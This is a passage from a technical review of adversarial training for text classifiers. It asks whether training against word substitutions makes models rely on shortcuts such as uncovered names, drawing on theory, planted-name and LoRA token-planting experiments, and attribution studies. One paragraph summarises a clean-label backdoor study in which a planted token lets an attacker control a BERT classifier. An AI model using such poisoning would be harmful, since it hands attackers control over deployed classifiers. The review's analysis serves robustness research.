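| Spurious only, with the spurious feature on three times the scale: (0, ⅓) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

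Splitting the weight between core and spurious features reduces the penalty under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but makes no difference under an ℓ∞ attack. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only the core features, an attacker with a limit on the total perturbation will concentrate it on them, so the model benefits from using spurious features too. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, so using spurious features doesn't help unless their scale is so large that a change of ε hardly affects them.

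The simulations followed this pattern. With five features, two of them core, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only after the experimenters scaled up the spurious features. Very strong ℓ1 attacks made all the weights equal, so the share settled at the proportion of features that were spurious.

Moayeri and colleagues also simulated a distribution shift by adding random noise to the relationship between the spurious and core features. They compared an adversarially trained model that could use all the features with one that could use only the core features. The first was consistently more sensitive to the shift, whichever attack they used in training (for ℓ∞ they set the scale of the spurious features to three). This connects the second and third claims of the hypothesis, though only in a simulated linear model.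 They also report that adversarially trained image classifiers rely more heavily on backgrounds.

Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data, but the penalty does not require it. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding identity for a finite training set. It also shows that ℓ∞ training resembles the Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and that ℓ2 training resembles ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing them. On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ training and the Lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights.

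### Restricting the attack to some features

In Theorem 1 the attacker can change every feature, whereas a substitution attack cannot change an uncovered name. The following step extends the theorem to that case and is not a result of the paper. Let A be the set of features that the attacker can change, and fix δ at zero everywhere else. The derivation is the same as before, except that only the weights in A, written θ_A, contribute to the damage:

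$$L_A(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \|\theta_A\|_*\big)^2$$

Unattacked features carry no penalty, so their weights affect the loss only through σ_θ, the model's ordinary error. Training therefore sets those weights to the values that best restore the predictions the attack has weakened.

With one attacked core feature and one unattacked name, the solution is simple. Give both features a variance of 1, let ρ be the correlation between them, and let the true weights be 1 for the core feature and 0 for the name. If adversarial training reduces the core weight to a, the best weight for the name is

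$$b = \rho\,(1 - a)$$

For every unit of weight the core feature loses, the name gains ρ. If the label contains any noise, any positive ε reduces a below 1, so the name always gains weight. With only one attacked feature, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ penalties are identical, and the exception for ℓ∞ attacks no longer applies.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If ρ = 0.6, the core weight reaches zero when ε is about 1, or one standard deviation of the core feature. If ρ = 0.9, an ε of about 0.53 is enough, because the name is then a closer substitute for the core feature. With ρ = 0.6, the model that relies only on the name has an average squared error of 0.65 on unaltered data. The error rises to 1.37 if the correlation falls to zero and to 2.09 if it reverses. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.01, and one with the true weights would have an error of 0.01 whether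 or not the correlation changes.

The idea of unequal penalties is older than adversarial training of neural networks. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) gave each feature i its own disturbance budget c_i. They proved that minimising the worst-case error is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty of Σ c_i|θ_i|, so a feature with a budget of zero carries no penalty. Their disturbances apply to a feature's values across the whole training set rather than to each example separately, but the conclusion about unattacked features is the same. They observe that a feature keeps its weight only if it remains relevant under every permitted disturbance. An unattacked name that improves the predictions automatically meets this condition.

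*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers whose features form blocks that the attacker can disturb to different degrees. It divides the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error, the share of examples that the classifier gets right but the attacker can flip. Moving weight towards directions in which the attack is weak lowers the boundary error, but it raises the ordinary error when those directions fit the true rule less well. If all the features are alike, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. The features in different blocks are independent, so the model contains no shortcuts that stand in for core features. But it does show that the tendency to favour weakly attacked features also exists in classification and doesn't depend on the squared loss.

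### From norms to word replacements

Real substitution attacks replace whole words instead of adding small numbers to features, so the norms apply to them only by analogy. The norm that fits an attack best depends on how the attack limits the number of replacements.

Suppose the attacker may change at most k features, each by at most ε. Xu and colleagues mention this kind of limit as one their framework can handle. The best attack changes the k features with the largest weights, so the penalty is ε times the sum of those weights. When k = 1, this is the penalty of an ℓ1 attack, and when k equals the total number of features, it is the penalty of an ℓ∞ attack. A tight cap on the number of changed words therefore resembles a shared budget, and it favors a classifier that spreads its evidence over more words than the attacker can change. Some of those additional words may be shortcuts, including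 words the attacker could have changed but did not because it had reached the cap.

During training, Jia and colleagues let the attacker choose freely from every substitution set at once, which resembles an ℓ∞ attack. Such training does not reward spreading weight across words that have replacements. Moayeri and colleagues found that a spurious feature gains weight under ℓ∞ attacks if its scale is large, because a perturbation of the same size ε then does proportionally less damage. A name with no replacements is the extreme case, since the attack cannot change it at all.

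Tsipras and colleagues analysed almost the same situation, though not for text. Their model has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which agrees with the label in, say, 95% of examples. It also has many weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but with enough of them, their average predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy. For example, 10,000 weak features with means of ±0.04 are enough. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the means of all the weak features by changing each one by 0.08, while changing the sign of the strong feature would take a change of more than 1.

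Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a linear classifier in this setting gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training against any ε below 1 gives 95% on both, because the classifier relies entirely on the strong feature. They also proved that when the strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

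The weak features are like the many hints of opinion in a review, and the strong feature is like a name that the attack does not cover. The proof holds whether the strong feature is a core feature or a shortcut. If it is a shortcut and its agreement with the label later falls to 50%, the adversarially trained classifier can only guess, while the ordinary one keeps its clean accuracy.

Adversarial training that shifts all the embeddings in a text at once is close to training against an ℓ2 attack. The shifts also apply to names, but the linear theory predicts that a shared ℓ2 budget can still increase reliance on shortcuts.

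### Conditions in which an attack reduces reliance on a shortcut

The linear theory of Moayeri and colleagues explains how ℓ∞ training can leave a spurious feature unused. They acknowledge that it does not explain why some of their ℓ∞-trained image classifiers relied on backgrounds less than ordinarily trained ones did. In their linear model, ordinary training already gives spurious features zero weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce that weight further.

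Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, used a model in which ordinary training does rely on the shortcut. A core attribute always matches the label, and a spurious attribute matches it with probability ζ. The classifier receives only a noisy measurement of each. Because the core measurement is imperfect, the spurious one adds useful information as long as the correlation holds.

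The separability of an attribute, m, measures how easily a classifier can read the attribute from its measurement. Each attribute produces two clusters of values, one for each class, centred at +μ and −μ. Separability increases with the distance between the clusters relative to the noise. The outcome depends on ζ and on the separability of the core attribute, m₁, and of the spurious attribute, m₂.

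Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update of the classifier. Wang and colleagues studied a two-stage version instead. They found the best linear classifier for clean data, used it to alter every training example once, and then found the best linear classifier for the altered data. They tested both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious attribute no longer predicted the label.

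When the correlation was strong and the shortcut was easier to read than the core attribute (m₂ > m₁), both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks reduced accuracy on the shifted data. ℓ∞ attacks improved that accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and also improved it under a strong correlation when the core attribute was easier to read. ℓ2 attacks produced no consistent improvement. Experiments with synthetic data, including some with full adversarial training, gave matching patterns.

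A rough calculation suggests why both quantities matter. The core measurement's average agreement with the label is μ₁. The spurious measurement's is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because examples where the shortcut is wrong cancel some of those where it is right. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same ε from each average, so the smaller one loses a greater share of its value. The spurious average is smaller when μ₂ is less than 2.5 times μ₁ at ζ = 0.7, but only when μ₂ is less than about 1.1 times μ₁ at ζ = 0.95.

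This is an exception to the claim that adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts, but it probably does not extend to names that the attacks don't cover. The attacks in the model alter both measurements, but if the attacker could alter only the core measurement, ε would be subtracted only from the core average and the shortcut would become more valuable by comparison. Names may also be unusually easy to read. A surname is either present or absent, while the opinion in a review can depend on negation or irony, which suggests that m₂ often exceeds m₁.

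The theoretical maps also cover only very weak attacks, with an ε of 0.01 and cluster centres at distances of 0.5 to 3 from zero. Replacing a word is a much larger change. An illustration with an ε of 1 still showed more reliance on whichever attribute was easier to read.

### What the linear models leave out

A linear model can resist an attack only by reducing the weights of the attacked features. A language model can instead learn to treat synonyms alike and keep relying on their shared meaning. Because it was pretrained on general text, it may also represent "perfect" and "flawless" similarly before it sees any labelled reviews. Both advantages reduce q in the worked example, and with good enough replacements they would eliminate the pressure to rely on names.

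Normal distributions also describe names poorly. In the Gaussian models, every example has a value for every feature, so a spurious feature can compensate for a weakened core feature everywhere. A director's name can compensate only in the few reviews where it appears, and in most reviews the classifier would have to rely on other names or other unattacked tokens. The formula b = ρ(1 − a) therefore probably overstates the weight any single name can gain. Splitting rare surnames into pieces further weakens the link between name and label, because the same pieces occur in other words with other labels.

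Moayeri and colleagues list as a limitation that their analysis treats core and spurious features as separate. In text, the two often interact. For example, the name of a director known for horror films could change what "disturbing" implies about a film's quality. A transformer can represent this interaction, but a linear model can't because it gives each word a fixed weight. A transformer could also learn to use a name only when the opinion words are weak or contradictory. The name would then improve its robust accuracy, and it would lose little clean accuracy after a distribution shift because most unaltered reviews contain clear opinion words.

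Finally, the theorems describe the exact minimum of the worst-case loss, but practical training uses approximate attacks and only a few passes over the data. A classifier trained this way may still be far from the minimum, and its training may have favoured features that are easy to learn over those that are hard to attack.

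## Experiments with names planted in the training data

An experimenter can measure how much a classifier relies on a name by planting that name mostly in training reviews with one label, then testing the trained classifier on reviews where the name appears with the other label. If accuracy falls, the classifier was relying on the name. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) used "Spielberg" as their example of a word that is associated with positive reviews but doesn't express approval.

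Published experiments with planted names appear to cover only ordinary training. None trains a classifier against word substitutions on data where the label can be predicted from a name that the substitutions don't cover, so the hypothesis's second claim has not been tested directly. The existing experiments provide a baseline for how readily a classifier relies on a name without adversarial training.

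### How many reviews a name needs

Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in IMDB reviews. They cut each review to two sentences, keeping an actor's name where possible, and planted names by replacing existing ones of the same gender. In each GPT-2 classifier's training data, one "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. The table gives accuracy on negative test reviews, averaged over the four classifiers trained at each frequency.

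| Training reviews with the name | Accuracy with the original actor | Accuracy with the "good" actor | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2 (0.01%) | 75.5% | 74.8% | 1 |
| About 7 (0.03%) | 74.9% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 24 (0.1%) | 78.3% | 70.4% | 8 |
| 72 (0.3%) | 69.9% | 33.4% | 36 |
| About 250 (1%) | 76.8% | 3.6% | 73 |

The paper at one point gives the default frequency as 0.03%, or 72 reviews, but 72 of the 24,862 training reviews is 0.3%. The misprint matters because the name had almost no effect at a frequency of 0.03%.

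With 24 reviews per name, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points for two of the four "good" actors and by less than one point for the other two. Each actor had only one training run, so it is unclear whether the difference came from the name or the run. Reversing the names still lowered accuracy by 4 points when only 80% of each name's roughly 24 reviews had its usual label.

Most names that predict a label by chance appear in very few reviews, and names that rare had little effect in this study. Names that appear fairly often and have a real association with a label seem to be a larger problem, although the small effects of thousands of rare names could still add up. The two-sentence excerpts probably exaggerate how much classifiers rely on names, because they contain fewer opinion words than whole reviews.

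### The route from name to label

To find where a name takes effect, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the same review through the classifier twice, once with the planted name and once with a neutral one. They copied the activity of one component at a time from the neutral run into the planted-name run and recorded how far the label scores moved. In the route described earlier, the information about the name came mainly from the first layer. One attention head in the last layer had the largest direct effect on the label scores, and two heads in the layer before it contributed less.

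When the experimenters transplanted only this route's activity into positive reviews with neutral names, they reproduced 57% of the damage that the "bad" actor's name did. With the heads switched off, reversing the names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy with the original actors changed by less than one point. At least for frequent names, the name's influence could therefore be largely separated from how the classifier read the opinion words. For rarer names, the effect was spread over more components.

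Planted and natural shortcuts may also show up in the embeddings. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that spurious correlations make unrelated words cluster together in the embedding space.

### A single token in low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers now adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, determines how many parameters the developer trains.

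In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a date into every training review of one class and none of the other. They then inserted a date into all 25,000 test reviews.

| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No planted token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date in class 0 reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in class 1 reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

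One token thus decided about 98% of the answers. But the token was perfect evidence during training, which a director's name almost never is.

The effect of rank depended on how many tokens the experimenters planted. In an earlier version of the paper, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) planted one token in half the examples of a class. The gap between accuracy with and without the token grew from about 4 points at rank 1 to about 11 at rank 64. When planted tokens made up 10% of each affected text, the gap shrank as rank increased. In the revised paper, it fell from 20.1 points to 7.0 for the smallest model on IMDB, and Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that higher ranks make models more robust to heavy planting.

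The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than for the first. The gap measures how much the token helps when it accompanies the usual class, and a classifier that is already accurate without the token has little to gain from it. A smaller gap could therefore mean that the classifier got better at classifying ordinary text without relying on the token any less. The same objection applies to the gap of only about one point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a single token, accuracy on clean text stayed roughly flat across ranks, so the widening gap in that case is better evidence that reliance on the token increased.

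Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried to remove planted tokens by having language models paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing deleted stray markup but tended to keep dates and country names. In one test on film-review sentences, the paraphrases kept the names "Einstein" and "Tokyo" 76% of the time, and attempts to steer the classifier with them succeeded 83% of the time. Careful rewording preserves names for the same reason many substitution attacks do.

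### Learning a kind of name

A classifier can also learn a whole category of names as a shortcut. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) began each Yelp review with a sentence stating where the reviewer wrote it. In the training data, the place was always a city for one-star reviews, always a country for five-star reviews, and either one for the ratings in between. The test used cities and countries that had not appeared in training.

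BERT's accuracy was 65.0% when the test followed the same pattern as the training data and 38.1% when Zhou and colleagues reversed the pattern. On a four-way emotion task, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 33.7%. Since the places in the test were new, BERT must have learned the difference between cities and countries as well as, or instead of, particular names. On the Yelp reviews, BERT's macro F1, which averages a score combining precision and recall over the classes, fell from 0.652 to 0.318, while that of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fell only from 0.689 to 0.671. Size alone did not explain this difference, because the score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell slightly more than that of the 7-billion-parameter version.

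These results suggest that adversarial training can cover names without removing this shortcut. For example, an attack that replaces Tokyo with Paris changes the name but leaves the shortcut intact.

### Telling use from correlation

Planting works when the experimenter already knows what to plant. For natural data, Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method has a language model propose surface patterns without seeing the labels. Each pattern is a short computer test, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. The method keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.

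The last step is the editing test described earlier. A second language model checks that each edit kept the meaning. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits left the correct label unchanged.

On MNLI's sentence pairs, reducing the word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effects. It lowered the probability of "entailment", the label for a second sentence that follows from the first, by 11 to 15 points. The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not were all combinations of words associated with "contradiction". The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Neither model passed the test for this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava take this result as evidence that a model may not use a pattern even if it correlates strongly with a label. But the pattern may have failed the test for lack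 of examples, since it occurs in only 1% of contradictions and removing it had an average effect of 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for ordinary negation.

No pattern counted as used for film reviews, but this is little evidence about names, because all the patterns that reached this stage were groups of opinion words, such as "stupid" or "excellent". Removing them while keeping the sentiment changed the probability by less than one point on average. This suggests that an ordinarily trained BERT doesn't depend much on particular opinion words when others can express the same view. If that held under attack too, adversarial training would be less likely to make the classifier use names.

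In comments labelled for toxicity, by contrast, removing mentions of religious and ethnic groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. The edits often removed several patterns together, including insults, so these figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect. Still, the classifier here clearly used words for groups, which, like entity names, have few true synonyms.

### When two features compete

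Whether a classifier relies on a name or an opinion also depends on how readily it learns each. In 2026 experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, two features coincided perfectly in the training data. For example, one training set contained only Spanish code and English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted the texts by language. After fine-tuning, a single strength score for each feature predicted which one the classifier relied on in 92% of pairs.

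Adding counterexamples made classifiers rely more on the weaker feature, and the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. A few negative reviews of Halvorsen's films might therefore weaken the shortcut considerably, but they might not remove it. The actor names with 80% consistency had about five counterexamples each and still reduced accuracy when reversed. Training on word substitutions adds no counterexamples for a name the substitutions don't cover.

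### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a direct test comes from security research. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, studied attacks that plant a token in correctly labelled training examples to control the classifier later. BERT needed as little as a fifth of the usual number of these examples to learn to follow the token when a substitution attack had altered the other words in them. This fits the proposed mechanism, since the altered words pointed towards the wrong label while the token still reliably predicted the correct one.

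This procedure differs from adversarial training because the attack altered the selected examples only once, using another classifier, and BERT then trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training would also alter reviews without the planted token, and the attack would keep adapting to the classifier. The classifier could learn from those reviews that the substitutes mean the same thing, which would reduce its reliance on the token.

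A two-by-two experiment could settle the question by varying the training method and whether the attack can change a name. It needs two lists of names that are equally common and equally predictive in the training reviews. The attack can replace names on the first list with names that predict the other label, but it cannot change names on the second. The experimenter trains one classifier ordinarily and another adversarially on the same reviews. At test time, the experimenter swaps each name for one that predicts the other label and records how far each classifier's accuracy falls for each list.

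| Training method | Fall for covered names | Fall for uncovered names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | a | b |
| Adversarial | c | d |

The hypothesis predicts that d is larger than b. If d is smaller than b, the second claim is false for that attack and dataset. If d is larger, comparing c with a for the covered names shows whether the lack of replacements is responsible for the increase. If c exceeds a by the same amount, adversarial training has made the classifier rely more on names in general, perhaps by making the opinion words less reliable. The part of the increase due to the lack of replacements is (d − b) − (c − a). c should be smaller than a, because training against replacements probably weakens associations like the one that Kuleshov and colleagues describe for "definitely".

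The actor-name results suggest using between 24 and 72 reviews per name, which would leave room for reliance on the name to rise or fall, though whole reviews might need more. With 250, ordinary training already produces almost complete reliance, leaving almost no room for an increase. With seven, there may be too little reliance to measure. Each condition would need several training runs because the results varied so much between actors at 24 reviews.

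The experimenter should also swap the lists and repeat the training, in case one list is easier to learn, and should mix the kinds of names within each list so that the classifier can't learn a category instead. Training a third classifier on random replacements would show whether any added reliance on the names comes from the worst-case search or just from noisier text.

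## Tests of what adversarially trained models rely on

Some studies of adversarially trained classifiers don't concern names but still offer indirect evidence on the hypothesis's second claim. The results for text are mixed. The clearest increase in reliance on a shortcut is in image classifiers, which came to rely more on the background of the photograph.

### Attribution and deletion

Attribution methods give each word in a text a score for its contribution to the classifier's answer. The simplest ones use the gradient of the answer with respect to the word's embedding. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the gradients along a path from a blank text x′ to the real text x:

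$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here x_i is the embedding of word i and f is the classifier's output for a label. The word scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real text and the blank one. LIME, another common method, creates many altered copies of a text, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on them, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

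Attribution scores can mislead because they depend on the method. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in an embedding, whereas replacing one director's name, such as Halvorsen, with another shifts the embedding much further. Scores can also be unstable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can greatly change an explanation without changing the prediction it explains.

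Deletion and replacement tests measure reliance more directly, but *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) warns that word omission, like simple gradients, can misrepresent how a model works. Deleting "Halvorsen" from "Halvorsen has made a perfect thriller" leaves a broken sentence, and the classifier may react to that as well as to the missing name. If a review contains both "perfect" and "superb", deleting either one may have little effect even if the classifier uses both.

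Two classifiers are also harder to compare when they differ in confidence. In the worked example from the theory section, deleting the name lowers the probability of "positive" from 97% to 90%, a drop of 7 points. Halving the weights of both the name and the opinion word would leave their relative importance unchanged, but the drop would grow to 11 points because the classifier would start out less confident. Counting how often the answer flips is therefore safer.

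### The same answer for different reasons

A classifier's prediction can stay the same under attack but depend on different words. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, measured how often this happens. They trained four kinds of network on four datasets, using adversarial examples from TextFooler or PWWS. They then ranked the words in each test text and its attacked version by integrated gradients (IG) score, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

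The largest fall in agreement was for BERT on news topics under TextFooler:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Agreement between rankings (τ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.8% | 0.39 |
| Adversarial | 90.3% | 30.7% | 0.25 |
| FLAT | 94.1% | 32.3% | 0.45 |

Adversarial training raised agreement in 14 of the 32 combinations of network, dataset and attack, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in six. Nine of the 12 decreases occurred in the two transformers, BERT and the newer DeBERTa.

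In one example, TextFooler changed "jacquot 's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot 's tosca is a cure". An adversarially trained recurrent network rated both versions positive, but its top-ranked word moved from "treat" to "is". After the change, the network relied most on a verb that doesn't indicate quality, though it could have used the name of the film's director, Benoît Jacquot.

Kendall's τ is computed over all the words in a text, so it can't show whether names gained importance. The comparison may also be unfair to the adversarially trained classifiers, because an attack usually has to replace more words to fool a robust classifier, and the extra replacements alone could change the ranking.

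FLAT is Chen and Ji's remedy. It learns an importance score φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, the same in every context, and uses the scores to decide which words reach the classifier. The training objective adds a penalty to the ordinary prediction loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma \sum_{i:\,x_i \neq x'_i} \lvert \phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i} \rvert$$

The sum covers the words that the attack replaced, so it pushes "treat" and "cure" towards equal importance. Another term keeps most scores near 0.5, so only a few words can have very high or very low importance. FLAT had higher accuracy under attack and higher agreement than plain adversarial training in all 32 combinations. It also helped against attacks not used in training. Under the genetic attack, a convolutional network trained against TextFooler had 16.4% accuracy, lower than an ordinary network's 20.3%, while FLAT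 reached 55.0%.

The penalty has no effect on a name without replacements, because the name never appears in the sum. Chen and Ji report that FLAT gave high importance to some words that the attack had not replaced. These could be opinion words without close synonyms, but they could also be names.

A rationalization model selects part of a text, called the rationale, and predicts the label from that part alone, so the rationale serves as a built-in explanation. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for strings of irrelevant words that changed the rationale when inserted into a text but left the prediction mostly intact. Adversarial training aimed at stable predictions did little to make the rationales more stable. For a small recurrent model on film reviews, the attack did more damage after such training than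 before.

Unusually, the training data for that test included altered names. The alterations came from an earlier study that had changed nouns, places, numbers and named entities outside the passages people had marked as evidence. But the test inserted irrelevant strings instead of swapping names, so it doesn't show whether the models had learned to ignore names. The test covered one type of rationalization model on two datasets.

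### When each word matters less

Adversarial training could also reduce a classifier's reliance on every individual word. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, provide figures on this. They ranked the words in each text by the size of the gradient and deleted the top-ranked ones cumulatively. The average drop in the probability of the correct label was

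$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{-k})\big]$$

where x₋ₖ is the text without its k most important words and K is 40% of the text's length. They repeated the test with the least important words. The table averages their results over three networks and three sets of film reviews.

| Training | Drop from deleting important words | Drop from deleting unimportant words |
| --- | --- | --- |
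| Ordinary | 8.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Adversarial, with TextFooler | 5.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adversarial, with misspellings | 7.6 points | 2.6 points |

After training against TextFooler, important words had less influence in all nine cases, and unimportant words had less in seven. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since influence did not shift from important words to unimportant ones. But each classifier's own gradients determine which words count as important, so if adversarial training had made a director's name more influential, the name would have moved into the important group. Training against misspellings barely changed the average influence of either group, although that attack can alter names.

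A higher deletion score can also mean either that the explanations are more faithful or that the model relies more on a few words. Yoo and Qi found that the score rose after A2T training when they used LIME to choose which words to delete, and they took the rise as a sign of more faithful explanations.

Zhan and colleagues wanted to make words' influence more equal, because attacks succeed by changing the most influential words first. Their method, SIWCon, makes two copies of each training text, one missing some important words and the other missing some unimportant ones. It trains the network to represent both copies much like the original text and unlike other texts. The method needs no adversarial examples. It raised average accuracy under attack from 6.9% to 17.5%, and from 33.6% to 41.0% when added to adversarial training.

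Because SIWCon uses no substitution sets, it treats a name like any other word. If a name is one of the most influential words in a review, the method reduces its influence. But it also reduces the influence of "perfect", which may shift some weight to names that the classifier had ignored.

### Failures close to the test sentences

Robustness tests usually alter sentences from a fixed test set. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, also searched similarly worded sentences outside that set. They first used a language model to change up to six words in a test sentence, without requiring the meaning to stay the same, and then swapped a single word for a synonym. A sentence counted as vulnerable if the synonym swap changed the classifier's answer. The synonyms came from the list used to train the robust classifiers.

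| Network | Training | Genetic attack succeeds | Vulnerable sentence found nearby | Words changed to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 62% | 99.8% | 1.2 |
| Convolutional | Robust | 23% | 96.0% | 1.3 |
| Recurrent | Ordinary | 60% | 99.5% | 1.2 |
| Recurrent | Robust | 24% | 77.5% | 1.8 |
| Small transformer | Ordinary | 73% | 98.0% | 1.1 |
| Small transformer | Robust | 56% | 96.2% | 1.3 |

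The robust networks in the table were trained with interval methods or closely related ones. For the convolutional network, robust training cut the genetic attack's success rate by almost two thirds but hardly increased the distance to a vulnerable sentence.

One test sentence said that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". When the search changed "grease" to "musicals", a robust classifier rated the sentence 60% negative, and changing "bad" to "unhealthy" then made it 67% positive. The classifier still treated the two adjectives differently, but its prediction on the original sentence was too far from the decision boundary for that swap alone to flip the label. The example also suggests that a title irrelevant to the verdict can affect whether a synonym swap succeeds.

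These success rates overstate the problem somewhat. The search targets sentences on which the classifier is nearly undecided, and "unhealthy" is a poor synonym for "bad". In a sample of 100 vulnerable sentences, human judges thought the sentiment survived the synonym swap in 71%, compared with 85% of the original sentences.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to measure reliance on gendered words. They changed "actor" to "actress" and averaged the change in output over all the neighbouring sentences. The test data contained only two usable sentences for that pair, which the method expanded to 141,780. The swap made an ordinary recurrent network's output slightly more negative on the two originals, but more positive across the larger set. Names are just as rare in test data, so swapping them in a handful of reviews could get even the direction of the effect wrong. The measured bias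 was smaller when the network had also trained on gender-swapped sentences, as expected if training on substitutions for a word reduces reliance on it.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, tested whether robust training helps with negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained with an interval method that placed a small box around every word's embedding. For each comparison, they tested 20 networks of each kind on sentences built from templates and on examples from an earlier collection.

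Robust training improved accuracy on some tests and reduced it on others. On negated templates such as "this thriller movie is not very bad", ordinary convolutional networks got 38% right and robust ones got 50% or 47%, depending on the size of the box. Fully connected networks fell from 47% to under 30% on templates with mixed opinions, but improved slightly on the earlier collection's examples, from 70% to 71% or 72%. The ordinary networks scored far lower on both sets of templates than on the standard test set, where they were about 90% accurate, so even they had apparently learned to add up opinion words without taking the whole sentence into account. BERT, which had general pretraining, got 79% of the negated templates right.

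Some of the templates contained actors' names, as in "Despite Uma Thurman acted well", but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska did not measure the effect of changing the names. Their training also covered names, because it used a box of the same size around every embedding. The experiment therefore shows that robust training doesn't reliably teach a network to use the core features, but it doesn't show that robust training increases reliance on shortcuts.

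### Tracing a name through a robust model

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) compares each layer's attribution scores on clean and attacked text. This comparison can show which layers an attack disturbs, but not which words the model relies on.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 on the same text, attacking the word embeddings of only one copy during training. In the test, each copy read a sentence that named two people and then repeated one of the names, and it had to continue with the other name. Both copies were more than 99% accurate.

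Elimadi broke the models' internal activity down into features and counted 1,196 active at the relevant words in the robust copy and 1,612 in the ordinary copy. A second test measured the size of the smallest set of internal connections that could reproduce the behaviour. The robust copy needed 2,000 connections to recover 95% of it, and the ordinary copy needed 16,000. To recover only 70%, however, the robust copy needed more connections than the ordinary one (1,000 against 512).

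Neither copy was a classifier, and the name is the correct answer in this task rather than a shortcut, so the result is mainly a warning about attribution studies. If adversarial training concentrates attribution on fewer features, the model may have discarded its shortcuts or come to depend on one of them, and only changing the name can show which. The same tracing methods could still be used to compare the path from a planted name to the label in an ordinary classifier and a robust one.

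### Backgrounds in image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues tested the predictions of their linear theory on twenty adversarially trained image classifiers. The set combined two network sizes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five attack strengths. All had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five benchmarks compared them with ordinary classifiers:

| Benchmark | What it measures | After ℓ2 training | After ℓ∞ training |
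| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of its own | Larger loss in 9 of 10 | Larger loss in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | Larger loss in 10 of 10 | Larger loss in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object relative to noise on the background | Lower | Lower |
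| Salient ImageNet-1M | The same for core regions, with 1,000 classes | Lower | No consistent fall |
| ObjectNet | Accuracy on household objects in unusual settings, relative to ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |

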